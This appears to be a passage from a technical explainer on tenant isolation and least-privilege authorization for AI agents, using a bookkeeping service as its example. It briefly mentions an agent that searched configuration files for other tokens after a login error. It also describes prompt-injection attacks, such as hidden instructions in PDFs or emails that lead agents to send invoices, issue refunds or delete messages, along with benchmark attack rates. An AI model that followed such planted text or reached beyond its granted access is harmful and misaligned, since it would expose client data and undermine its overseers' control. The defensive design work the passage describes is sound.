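If an answer suits 20% of incoming questions but the cache reuses it for 25%, at least 5 of every 25 reuses, or 20%, are wrong.

*LaCache* notes that turning the cache off removes the danger but also all the savings, and proposes a defence that completely stopped one such attack with little delay. This helps against crafted questions, but it doesn't make a shared cache safe when two clerks ask the same question in good faith. Separate caches prevent both attacks from other tenants and honest mix-ups, but Birch must then pay for a fresh answer to a general tax question even if Alder asked it an hour ago.

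### Agent memory and conversation history

Many agents keep notes between conversations so that the clerk doesn't have to explain Alder's refund policy each time. Software retrieves the relevant notes when a new task begins, which makes memory another document store. The tenant condition therefore has to apply to it too.

The model writes the notes itself, unlike ordinary documents. Suppose one accountant at the bookkeeping service looks after both Alder and Birch, and while working on Alder's books, the agent notes that Holt Joinery disputes its invoices. If the note goes into a memory attached to the accountant, the agent may mention it while working for Birch. The host should label each note with the tenant of the current session, without letting the model choose or change the label. Saved conversations need the same label, because agents often search them or summarise them into notes.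 The drawback is that the agent can't use what it learned at Alder when it works for Birch, even something as harmless as how to read a particular bank's statements.

A service can also keep less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, point to earlier work in which an attack extracted private information from agent memory. In their design, each department of an organisation has its own model instance and document store, and software destroys the conversation, uploaded files and temporary embeddings when a session ends. They tested it with three departments as tenants: human resources, finance, and research and development. Users in each department asked for the others' secrets, such as salaries. The leakage rate is an average over every pair of an asking department *a* and a target department *v*:

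**leakage rate = average over all pairs (*a*, *v*) of (answers to *a* that reveal *v*'s data ÷ questions *a* asked about *v*)**

No question succeeded, so the rate was zero. This is weak evidence of isolation, because the finance department's model had no access to salaries and could not have revealed them. A more informative test would have the departments share a model server, a cache or a memory store, and check whether any data leaked between them. An average can also hide a serious fault. Three departments make six ordered pairs, so if one pair leaked 30% of the time and the others never did, the average rate would be only 5%.

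Separate tests of the infrastructure did find leaks. Two of 35 attempts to obtain database credentials succeeded, and 2 of 20 entries in a shared log exposed data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested whether deletion worked when something else went wrong.

| Test of deletion | Trials | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| App crashes while deleting files on the user's device | 30 | 3 |
| Network or server fails during deletion of the server's copies | 30 | 4 |
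| Something delays the timer that triggers deletion | 10 | 2 |
| Screenshot captures the conversation | None | 50%, assumed |

The paper's headline success rate of 76.75% is the average of the four rows, including the assumed one. Without the assumed row, deletion worked in 61 of 70 trials, or 87%. The app sent its deletion request to the server only once, so a dropped connection could leave the data in place. A server that deletes old sessions on its own schedule would be safer. Even perfect deletion would protect Alder only after a session ends, and the user would lose the convenience of an agent that remembers.

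### Replies that reach the wrong user

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to an open-source library that connected the company's servers to a cache of user information. The library kept a pool of open connections and reused them, which went wrong as follows:

1. The server sends a request for one user's data over a connection.
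2. Something cancels the request before the server reads the reply.
3. The connection goes back into the pool with the reply still waiting in it.
4. The server uses the connection for a different user's request and reads the old reply as the answer.

The old reply usually caused an error because it was the wrong type of data, but it looked valid when the type matched. A change to OpenAI's server on 20 March caused a spike in cancelled requests. For nine hours, the bug may have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in that period. These included names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believes very few people's data actually reached someone else.

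Every request had the right identity and the error was in the reply, so a check on who was asking would not have caught this bug. OpenAI added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. Such a check needs only one comparison per reply if every stored item includes its owner's identifier. Engineers can also close a connection after a cancelled request, though this requires opening a new one.

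Asana, which makes project management software, had a longer exposure in 2025. On 1 May it released a server for the Model Context Protocol so that customers' agents could work with their projects. According to the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana found a bug on 4 June that could have shown users data from other organisations, and took the server offline. In its quarterly report for the period to July, Asana attributes the exposure to a flaw in its implementation of the protocol. Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), and the data at risk included comments and uploaded files. UpGuard reports no sign that anyone outside an affected organisation viewed its data.

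The quarterly report gives no technical detail, so the cause may have been a session mix-up, a missing permission check or something else. The new route for agents exposed data for about five weeks, much as ChromaDB's old web addresses bypassed its tenant check. SANS's *NewsBites*, a security newsletter, reports that Asana kept the feature off until 17 June and reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand.

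### Fine-tuned weights and embeddings

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples. The bookkeeping service might fine-tune a model on all its clients' letters to teach it how they write to customers. Training spreads what the model learns across its weights, and no weight is marked as Alder's, so no filter can withhold what the model learned from Alder's letters when Birch asks a question. Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, and this one might show Birch a line from Alder's letters. If Alder later left the service, the reliable way to remove its data would be to retrain the model without it.

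The simplest protection is to keep clients' data out of training and supply it through retrieval, where filters work. If fine-tuning is worth the effort, each client can have its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that software adds to a shared base model. The host chooses both the adapter and the search filter from the clerk's login. Adapters take up storage and time to load, but this need not rule them out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite a system that supports thousands of adapters on modest hardware. They also cite a method that can merge adapters to match a user's permissions. That may suit a manager who works across two departments, but merging Alder's adapter with Birch's would again risk exposing one client's data to the other.

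Embeddings are easier to separate, but people may underestimate how much they reveal. An embedding has to preserve much of a passage's meaning for search to work, and a model trained for the purpose can recover part of the text. Somebody with access to Alder's embeddings can also compare them with their own text to find out whether Alder holds anything similar. Because embeddings look like meaningless lists of numbers, a developer might copy them into a test database or monitoring tool that would never receive the documents. Embeddings therefore need the same tenant label and access rules as their source passages, and the service should delete both together. This makes test copies and monitoring less convenient.

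### What separate encryption keys protect

A service can encrypt each tenant's stored data with a different key, so a thief who copies a disk or a backup can't read Alder's files without Alder's key. If Alder leaves, the service can destroy the key and make every encrypted copy unreadable, including old backups that would be hard to find. But the service has to manage many keys, and if it loses one, it loses that tenant's data.

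This protection ends when the host decrypts an invoice for the model. The model's answer, memory notes and key-value cache all come from the decrypted text. If the host puts Alder's answer in a shared cache and later returns it to Birch, Alder's key does not prevent the leak.

Encrypting the cache as well can help, depending on how the host chooses the key. If the host takes the key from the requester's login, a mix-up like OpenAI's ends in an error, because the second user's key can't decrypt the first user's data. But if the host fetches the key listed in each record, the second user can read the first user's data.

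Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose keys that expire, for documents that users upload to public models. They compute each key as

***K* = *H*(seed ‖ validity period ‖ session identifier)**

where *H* is a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length value, the seed is a secret random value, and ‖ joins the parts together. They claim that nobody can recompute the key once the period is over. But a hash function gives the same output for the same input on any date, so the key really expires only when somebody destroys the seed. They also claim that anything a public model's provider logs would remain unreadable. A model needs readable text to summarise a document, however, and the provider could log that text.

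### Testing isolation with marker records

A tenant can't easily notice that its data has reached someone else, so the operator has to look for leaks. One way is to plant invented records that could have come from only one place, and then search for them where they don't belong. For the bookkeeping service, a test could work like this:

1. Create an invented record for each tenant and each kind of storage, such as an invoice, a memory note and a saved conversation. Put a different long random code in each, along with an unusual made-up fact, such as a bill of £4,817.36 for a walnut lectern.
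2. Log in as Alder and ask about the records, so that they pass through the caches and the agent's memory. Check that Alder can find every one.
3. Log in as Birch and ask similar questions through every route, including any server for outside agents.
4. Search Birch's answers, tool results and full model inputs for Alder's codes and facts.
5. Repeat the test in the other direction, and again after deleting the records.

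The check in step 2 is needed because if the memory store failed to save Alder's note, Birch would not find it either, and the test would wrongly pass. Fahey used the same kind of control, confirming that each provider's cache worked within a single account before interpreting an absence of matches between accounts. The test includes a made-up fact because a model may paraphrase a record and drop its code. It searches the model's input because the model may receive Alder's note and not mention it. If a code does turn up, it identifies the store that leaked.

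The strength of a clean result also depends on the number of attempts. If *n* independent attempts produce no leak, the operator can be 95% confident that the true leak rate is below about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when *p* is close to 3/*n*. So 300 clean attempts rule out only rates above about 1%, and a rate just below that would still be far too high for a service that handles thousands of requests a day. This bound applies only to the conditions tested. OpenAI's bug appeared when the server cancelled requests, so to find it a tester would have had to send many requests at once and cancel some of them.

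Markers can't reveal a timing leak, because no text crosses the boundary. To detect one, the operator needs a comparison like Gu and colleagues', in which one tenant sends random prompts and another measures response times. For fine-tuned models, the operator has to plant the markers before training, and a model may memorise a real letter that appears many times but forget a marker that appears once. In the live service, markers can stay in place permanently, with software that raises an alarm whenever one tenant's marker appears in another's session.

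## Least privilege and whose authority a tool call uses

Tenant isolation keeps Birch's records away from the model while the agent works for Alder. The agent can still harm Alder, for instance by refunding the wrong customer or emailing an invoice to a stranger. Least privilege limits that harm by giving a program only the permissions its current task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Resolving the Holt Joinery complaint requires two invoices, one refund and one email. Developers usually set an agent's permissions before knowing what the clerk will ask, so they tend to allow much more than a task like this requires.

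Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at several levels. The host can hide `issue_refund` from a clerk who only asks questions, or show it but restrict it to Holt Joinery. It can remove bank details from an invoice before the model reads it. If a second agent takes over part of the work, the host can give it fewer permissions than the first.

A permission is one thing that a rule allows, such as reading an Alder invoice. An agent can combine permissions to cause effects that no rule mentions, and Zhou and Zhang use the word "authority" for everything it can reach and cause. `read_invoice` and `send_email` are each reasonable tools, but an agent with both can send any of Alder's invoices to anyone. An agent can also cause effects through other software. If it may edit Alder's address book, and a monthly program emails statements to the addresses in it, the agent can redirect a customer's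 statements without permission to send email.

Microsoft warned in July 2026 that an agent connected to email, files, support tickets and code may have broad access overall even if each connection looks low-risk. The number of ordered pairs of tools rises from 12 with four tools to 380 with 20, so a team that approves tools one at a time leaves most combinations unexamined.

### Hardy's compiler and the service-wide key

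In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its customers used a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX.

1. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in SYSX. To make this possible, staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.
2. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output.
3. One customer named the billing file, which was also in SYSX.
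4. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system found that the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the company's billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission over SYSX, and no way to specify which one to use. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. Security engineers call the underlying condition ambient authority, meaning that a program's rights apply to every request it makes, whatever the request is for.

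Hardy found no good patch. Banning file names in SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to that directory, and banning only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare let the compiler choose explicitly between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

The bookkeeping agent can make the same mistake. Suppose the host reaches the invoice store with a single key that can read every firm's invoices. A clerk at Alder mistypes an invoice number and enters one that belongs to Birch. The model proposes `read_invoice` with that number, the store accepts the key, and the clerk sees Birch's invoice. The tenant filter never runs because there was no search. As at Tymshare, the program uses its own authority to act on a name the user supplied.

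Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and authorizes its holder to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Similarly, the bookkeeping host could return a random handle for each Alder invoice a search finds. If `read_invoice` accepted only handles from the clerk's own session, a mistyped number would not open any invoice.

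Surapani and colleagues write that confused deputies cannot arise where programs hold only such references, although they found no agent framework that works this way throughout. Their claim is too strong for language models. In Hardy's solution, a programmer decides in advance which capability goes with which output, whereas a model decides each time, based on text that other people may have written. A hidden instruction in a supplier's PDF could still lead the agent to email an Alder invoice for which it properly holds a handle. Capabilities keep the agent from accessing Birch's invoices, but they don't stop it from misusing the access it needs for its task.

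### The agent's account, the user's rights or a narrower grant

Microsoft observes that teams often don't decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, its user's, or a mix of the two. The choice determines what a mistake or a hidden instruction can do.

| Arrangement | If the clerk asks for Birch's invoice | What a hidden instruction could use |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The store returns it if the account covers every firm | Everything the account may do for any user |
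| The clerk's full rights | The store refuses | Everything the clerk may do, including changing Alder's bank details |
| A narrower grant for the task | The store refuses | Holt Joinery's invoices, one refund and one email |

A separate account suits an agent whose work belongs to no particular user. Microsoft recommends a dedicated account with a named owner and a stated purpose, which also makes it easy to shut off. But such accounts tend to accumulate permissions. In Microsoft's example, a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants it more permissions than it needs instead of redesigning the role. A shared account also lets every user act through the agent with permissions that only some of them should have.

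Using the clerk's rights solves that problem but gives the agent more access than it needs, since most of what she may do has nothing to do with Holt Joinery. The narrower grant is the safest of the three, but a person or a program has to work out which permissions the task needs.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, separates impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the invoice store cannot distinguish the agent from the clerk, while delegation identifies the agent as acting for her. Either kind of grant can be limited in what it allows and how long it lasts, but only delegation lets the store enforce a rule such as "clerks may change bank details, but agents may not".

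### Effective authority as an intersection

The user, the operator and the task each set limits, and the agent should be able to do only what all three allow:

**effective authority = *U* ∩ *O* ∩ *T***

*U* is what the user may do, *O* is what the operator lets the agent do, and *T* is what the task requires. The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. For amounts of money, the overlap is the lowest limit.

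| Action | *U*: clerk | *O*: operator | *T*: task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Holt Joinery's invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Refund Holt Joinery | Up to £500 | Up to £1,000 | Up to £480 | Up to £480 |
| Read other Alder customers' invoices | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Change Alder's bank details | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Read Birch's invoices | No | Yes | No | Refused |

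*U* and *O* matter even though *T* is the tightest limit in every row of this example, because *T* is the least reliable of the three. Somebody has to infer it from a sentence like "sort it out", and a program that does so may get it wrong. If *T* wrongly included Birch's invoices, *U* would still exclude them, and if it included the bank details, *O* would exclude those. *T* may also have to change during the task, since nobody knows the refund should be £480 until the agent has read the invoices.

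*The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's August 2026 proposal from the internet company Cloudflare, builds this rule into a design. Software takes the permissions in an approved template for the task and keeps only those held by both whoever started the task and the agent service. It then applies the rules of the tenant and the data's owner. The agent can ask for less access than the result allows, but never more. Silverlock supports the rule by argument and gives no test results.

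Hardy's compiler had good reason to write to a statistics file that its users could not change, but a strict intersection would have stopped it. Alder might likewise want a clerk to see the total wage bill without seeing anyone's salary. A separate tool can allow this if it has its own narrow account, performs one fixed calculation and returns only the total. The intersection then applies to running the tool, so the clerk needs permission to run it. The tool must not accept a file name or a query from the agent, or it becomes another confused deputy.

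A scheduled job is harder to handle because no user is present to supply *U*. For example, the agent matches Alder's bank payments to its invoices at two o'clock every night and posts a summary. If *U* is empty, the intersection is empty too and the job can't run. If the host drops *U*, the job runs with everything the operator allows, which may include Birch's ledger. Instead, the host can use the rights of the person at Alder who set up the job as *U*. Silverlock's example is a nightly reconciliation with a ten-minute limit. Its template lists one payment report, two ledgers, a support channel at the payment company and one fixed-format message to the finance team.

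The host should look up those rights every night, because a copy from the day the job began would preserve access that the person has since lost. The job will therefore stop if the finance manager who set it up leaves Alder. Alder could avoid that by giving the job its own account, with rights that Alder sets and a named owner who reviews them. The rule still works, although permission given months ago is weaker evidence of what Alder wants than a clerk's request this morning.

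The rule becomes restrictive when several people share an agent, because it limits the agent to what every one of them may see. Bhatt and colleagues' rule similarly limits an answer to what all its readers may see. Silverlock describes the shared-agent case as an open problem and doubts that anyone can build a complete solution today.

### A delegated call, step by step

Token exchange is one way to put a narrow grant into practice. It extends OAuth, the common standard for letting one program act for a user at another without the user's password. The program presents an access token, a value that proves what it may do, and an authorization server issues these tokens. For the clerk's invoice, the process could work like this:

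1. The clerk signs in, and the host receives a token that identifies her and her employer.
2. The model proposes `read_invoice`. The host sends the authorization server the clerk's token, to show whom the request is for, and its own token, to show who will act. It also has to authenticate itself, or anyone who stole the clerk's token could trade it for others.
3. The host specifies an audience, meaning the service that will receive the new token, and a scope, a label for the kind of access. Here they are the invoice store and `invoices.read`.
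4. The authorization server applies its policy, which can include the intersection rule, and issues a token. If the scope differs from the one the host requested, the reply has to include it.
5. The new token expires quickly. In the standard's worked example it lasts one minute.
6. The host sends the token with the call. The invoice store checks the issuer, audience, expiry time and scope, and then checks whether this clerk may read this particular invoice.

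When the clerk mistypes the number, only the last check in step 6 protects Birch, because everything in the token is correct, including her identity, the audience and the scope. Microsoft, like Saltzer and Schroeder, advises a fresh check on every call.

The host should request a separate token for each service. A single token requested for several scopes at several services grants every scope at every service. For example, a token for "read" and "write" at the invoice store and the payroll system would let the agent write to payroll even if it only needed to read there. Jones and colleagues note that an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Cancelling the clerk's login may therefore leave the agent's token working until it expires, which is a good reason to keep its lifetime short.

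An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it. A newer standard, DPoP, ties a token to a secret key, so a thief needs both. Silverlock points out that DPoP's proof covers the type of request and the web address but not the contents. If something changed a refund from £480 to £4,800 after the host approved it, the proof would not reveal the change, so the host has to send exactly the request it checked.

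Services also differ in how they record the agent's part in a token. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard, proposes a consistent format because existing standards do not define one. Until services agree on a format, an outside service may recognise the clerk and miss the agent. (How a log should record the chain is a matter for audit logs.)

### Why a scope cannot express a task

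A scope such as `files.read` specifies a kind of operation. Surapani and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify the purpose, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients, the number of uses or when the task ends. With `invoices.read`, an agent that needs two of Alder's invoices can read all of them. The service could define a scope for each customer, but it would need thousands of scopes and still couldn't express "one refund of at most £480".

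Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, let a program send a structured description in place of a label. For the refund, the description might contain:

```
action:    refund
customer:  Holt Joinery
invoice:   A-3318
maximum:   £480
uses:      1
expires:   17:00 today
```

The payment service can compare each field with the call it receives, and a person can read the description before approving it. But the service's developers have to write code for every field, and a service that ignores "uses" will allow a second refund. Somebody must also fill in the fields. Surapani and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is now turning a request in ordinary language into limits that software can enforce, rather than the token's format. Some systems attempt this step automatically.

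### Narrowing a grant for a sub-agent

Suppose the main agent hands the invoices to a sub-agent, which will compare them and report back. The sub-agent needs to read invoices but not issue refunds. The host could request a new token from the authorization server or narrow the grant it already has. Narrowing a grant as it passes from one program to another is called attenuation, and *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token designed for it.

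A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. The invoice store keeps a root key *K*, and each caveat adds a link to the chain:

***s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)**

***s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "customer is Holt Joinery")**

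***s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "operation is read")**

The main agent's macaroon has the first caveat and the signature *s*₁. To make one for the sub-agent, the host adds the second caveat, computes *s*₂ and leaves out *s*₁. The sub-agent can add further caveats in the same way. It can't remove "operation is read", because it would need *s*₁ to produce a valid signature without that caveat. When the macaroon arrives with a request, the invoice store recomputes the chain from *K*, compares the result with the signature and checks that the request satisfies every caveat. Adding a later caveat that permits refunds would have no effect, because the request must still satisfy "operation is read".

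The host can do all this without contacting the authorization server or the invoice store, so it is practical to make a new macaroon for every subtask. A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, such as one that screens for abuse.

The mathematics guarantees that the sub-agent's grant is no wider than its parent's, but the grant may still be wider than the subtask requires. Ordinary code in the host should choose the caveats, because a misled main agent might leave them out. The store must be able to interpret each caveat, and only the store can verify the macaroon, because only it has the root key. Anyone who copies a macaroon can use it within its limits. A sub-agent that holds two macaroons has the authority of both, so a read-only sub-agent stops being read-only if another agent passes it a macaroon for refunds.

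### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. The current authorization rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), date from 28 July 2026 and make authorization optional. Implementations that support it over the web should follow the OAuth rules, while tools that run as local programs should take their credentials from the computer's environment. For implementations that follow the rules, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a strong recommendation.

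| Rule | Strength |
|---|---|
| The client, the program that connects the agent, specifies which server a token is for | Must |
| The server rejects tokens meant for any other service | Must |
| The server never passes the client's token on to another service | Must |
| The client sends its token with every request, and never in the web address | Must |
| The server states the scopes an operation needs, and the client requests only those | Should |
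| The authorization server issues short-lived tokens | Should |

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids an MCP server from forwarding the token it receives to another service. If a bookkeeping service's MCP server calls a bank, it needs a separate token from the bank's own authorization server, so a token leaked from one service is useless at the other. The document also requires a server that uses one fixed identity at an outside service to get the user's consent for each newly registered client. This prevents a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker's client benefits from consent the user gave to a different client.

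The rules on scope support least privilege less well. When a token lacks a scope, the client requests a new one with the missing scope and all the earlier scopes. An agent that begins with `invoices.read` therefore has refund and email rights too by the end of the Holt Joinery task, and a hidden instruction that arrives late can make the agent use all three. The host can limit this by discarding the token after each task. Silverlock would also refuse any added scope beyond the limit set at the start.

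The specification does not define rules for individual tools or their arguments. It requires servers to prevent unauthorized parties from accessing data but leaves the method to each server's developer, so the check that protects Birch's invoice still depends on that developer.

*Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an extension, stable since June, that lets companies manage access to MCP servers centrally. The company's login service controls which servers each employee's agent may use, based on the employee's groups and role, and employees no longer see a consent screen for each server. This prevents staff from connecting personal accounts by mistake, but because groups and roles describe a job, the limits for a particular task have to come from elsewhere.

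Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up with the specification. Brennenstuhl, in *Agent authorization, on the record*, is comparing 39 public servers with 23 requirements of the specification's July version. By 3 November the project had observations for 611 of the 897 server-requirement pairs.

### Credential brokers

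Even a narrow token is dangerous in the model's input, because the model could repeat it in an answer or save it in a memory note. A credential broker keeps it out. The broker is a program that holds the secret and attaches it after the model has made its request:

1. The model proposes `issue_refund` with an invoice and an amount, but no key.
2. The host checks the call against the task's grant and passes it to the broker, together with the clerk's identity.
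3. The broker selects the right credential, adds it to the request and sends the request to the payment service.
4. The broker removes any credentials from the reply and returns the rest to the model.

Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems of this kind. MiniScope handles an agent's requests during a session without showing the agent any reusable credential. SUDP ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation, and the program that holds the credential performs only the operation that matches that description. A broker would also have helped in the case where an Anthropic agent searched configuration files for other tokens after a login error, provided that nobody had left tokens in those files.

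A broker protects the secret from theft but does not prevent its misuse. If a hidden instruction leads the model to refund the wrong customer, and the grant permits that refund, the broker will attach a valid key to the request. A broker that holds one service-wide key and ignores the clerk's identity will fetch Birch's invoice for Alder, which makes the broker the confused deputy.

The broker must send each secret only to fixed addresses. If the model can choose the web address, an attacker can have the broker send the key to a server the attacker controls. Some services include the incoming request, key and all, in their error messages, and the broker may miss a key that comes back in an altered form. The agent must also have no other route to the network, or it can use any credential it finds without going through the broker. Because the broker holds the keys for every client, an intruder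 who takes it over gains access to both Alder and Birch. A separate broker for each client would contain that damage, but would mean more programs to run and update.

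## Choosing and enforcing permissions for each task

Before the host can check a call against the task's grant, somebody has to turn a request like "sort it out" into a list of permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the developer of ordinary software knows what it will do, whereas an agent in effect writes a new program for every request. In their example, a user of GitLab, a site where programmers manage code, tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue, write in its comment box and do nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by now it has read text that strangers wrote. Clearing its context and starting again would be safe, but the agent would lose everything it had learned.

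The permissions also depend on the agent's plan. To settle the Holt Joinery complaint, the agent could read two invoices, or it could send Alder's whole sales ledger to an outside analysis service and look for duplicates there. The second plan might need every permission it requests, and it would still be a bad plan. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look first for a plan π that does the job well enough and satisfies

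***A*(π) ⊆ *G***

where *A*(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs and *G* is the set the agent already has. It should ask for more only if it finds no such plan. Some plans are hard to rank, for example when one needs a sensitive local file and another needs to show a less sensitive one to an outsider.

### A policy for refunds

One policy can limit when the model sees `issue_refund`, which refunds it may make and what data comes back:

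```
show    issue_refund  after read_invoice returns A-3318
forbid  issue_refund  when amount > 500
allow   issue_refund  when invoice == "A-3318" and amount <= 480
return  amount, confirmation number
```

The host applies "forbid" rules first, then "allow" rules, and refuses any call that matches neither. It allows a £480 refund on A-3318. It refuses a £5,000 refund because the refund matches the "forbid" rule, and a £480 refund on any other invoice because no rule allows it. The last line removes everything else in the payment service's reply, such as Holt Joinery's bank details, before the model reads it.

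The "show" line filters the list of tools, as Uppala's proxy did, but at each step. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) argues that a useful tool can still be too risky to show until the agent has trusted evidence that the action is authorized. In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) add an earlier stage in which they run each tool's code to find out what it does, because its description may be wrong or malicious. They then hide high-risk tools until a step needs them.

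### Permissions written by hand

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, built a framework in which people grant permissions and software checks them. Each permission combines a resource with an action. Permission to read any Holt Joinery invoice could be the action "read" on

`Firm(Alder)::Customer(Holt Joinery)::Invoice(?)`

where the question mark stands for any value. When the agent calls `read_invoice`, the check works like this:

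1. AC4A intercepts the call, and a function supplied by the bookkeeping application works out which resources and actions it needs.
2. AC4A takes the needed resources and subtracts whatever each granted permission covers, counting only permissions for the same action.
3. If nothing remains, the call goes ahead. Otherwise AC4A refuses it.

Because of the subtraction, several permissions can together satisfy one call. For example, a request for March and April invoices passes if the agent has a permission for each month. The same scheme applies to parts of web pages.

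AC4A relies on the application to describe its calls correctly and on the user to grant the right permissions. Even if both do so, permitted data can reveal forbidden data. Sharma and Grossman give the example of an agent that is allowed to read only this week's calendar but learns about next week from an event marked "weekly". They demonstrated AC4A on case studies, including a flight booking that involved a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet, but did not measure attack success.

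Writing permissions by hand for each task is laborious. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested task-limited credentials using a reviewed list of permitted actions for every task. That is feasible in a laboratory, but a clerk with forty complaints to settle would spend longer writing permissions than issuing refunds. Handwritten rules suit limits that rarely change, like the £500 ceiling.

### Permissions taken from an existing hierarchy

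Many services have already sorted their operations into OAuth scopes. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use these to find the narrowest permissions for a plan. Their software reads each service's public documentation and lists the operations that each scope allows. If one scope allows everything another does and more, it ranks above the other. The agent then submits its plan, and a solver chooses scopes so as to

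**minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ, with at least one chosen scope for every operation in the plan**

Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if the solver chooses scope *v* and 0 otherwise, and a scope's cost is the number of operations it allows. If the user hasn't yet granted the chosen scopes, MiniScope prompts them for permission. It then checks every call against the scopes they granted.

A solver is necessary because choosing the narrowest scope for each operation may not give the narrowest set overall. Suppose a plan has two operations, one in a scope of 8 operations and the other in a scope of 9, and both are also in a third scope of 12. The two smaller scopes add up to 17 operations, while the shared scope has only 12. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available in more than one way. Scope names are also unreliable, since some scopes that sound narrower allow more operations.

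Zhu and colleagues gave five language models the same task of finding the minimal permissions for each request. The three proprietary models succeeded on 70–83% of requests, and the two open ones on 20–34%. The solver added 1–6% to the running time. The researchers also examined the connectors through which ChatGPT and Claude reach outside services, and in December 2025 reported six that requested more permissions than their tools needed.

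| Connector | Operations allowed by the permissions requested | Operations allowed by the minimal permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, advertised only reading but requested permission to change and delete emails.

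MiniScope can't restrict permissions more finely than the available scopes allow, so it usually can't limit refunds to one customer. It also relies on a plan written by the agent, which may already have read hostile content. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, an email contains an instruction to delete the email after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope correctly identifies that the plan needs permission to delete, and the user has to notice that the request makes no sense. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the user's habits. Zhu and colleagues measured permissions, speed and user effort, but not how often attacks succeed.

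### Permissions written by a model

A model can write finer rules than a scope allows, if software limits the damage from its mistakes. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, whose "allow" and "forbid" rules the refund policy above borrows, do it as follows:

1. A model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the first policy. It has seen no outside text yet.
2. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change. It sees the call but not the result, so a hostile document cannot influence this decision.
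3. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver, a program that can prove whether a logical statement holds for every possible input, tests whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not.
5. If it allows none, the change takes effect. If it allows even one, somebody has to approve it.

Suppose the first policy lets the agent refund Holt Joinery up to £500. After the agent reads the invoices, the model can narrow the policy to £480 on A-3318 without approval. If a line in the supplier's PDF leads the model to also allow a refund to the supplier, the solver detects the expansion and Progent holds it for approval.

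Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones.

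These figures assume a careless user who approves every expansion. The first policy alone, without updates, cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from reading the request before any hostile content arrived. With careful human review the rate was zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who understood security and would reject a malicious address. Only 6% of updates needed approval. The researchers left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls.

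*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with PAuth, a design that predicts the exact call. The user's request goes to every service involved, and each service's own model translates it into the call that the service should accept. If the clerk writes "refund the later of Holt Joinery's two March invoices in full", the payment service should accept one refund equal to the amount on that invoice. The invoice store signs the amount, £480, and a record of where it came from. The agent can't forge this signature. The payment service checks the signature and the record, so it rejects a refund of £481, or one of £480 to anyone else. In the paper's tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls, which changed amounts, swapped tools or skipped conditions.

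That is an excellent result on requests clear enough to translate. PAuth assumes that the request is unambiguous, unlike "Sort it out", and that the user has read it carefully. It also requires every service to run a capable model.

### Whether a model can be trusted to write the policy

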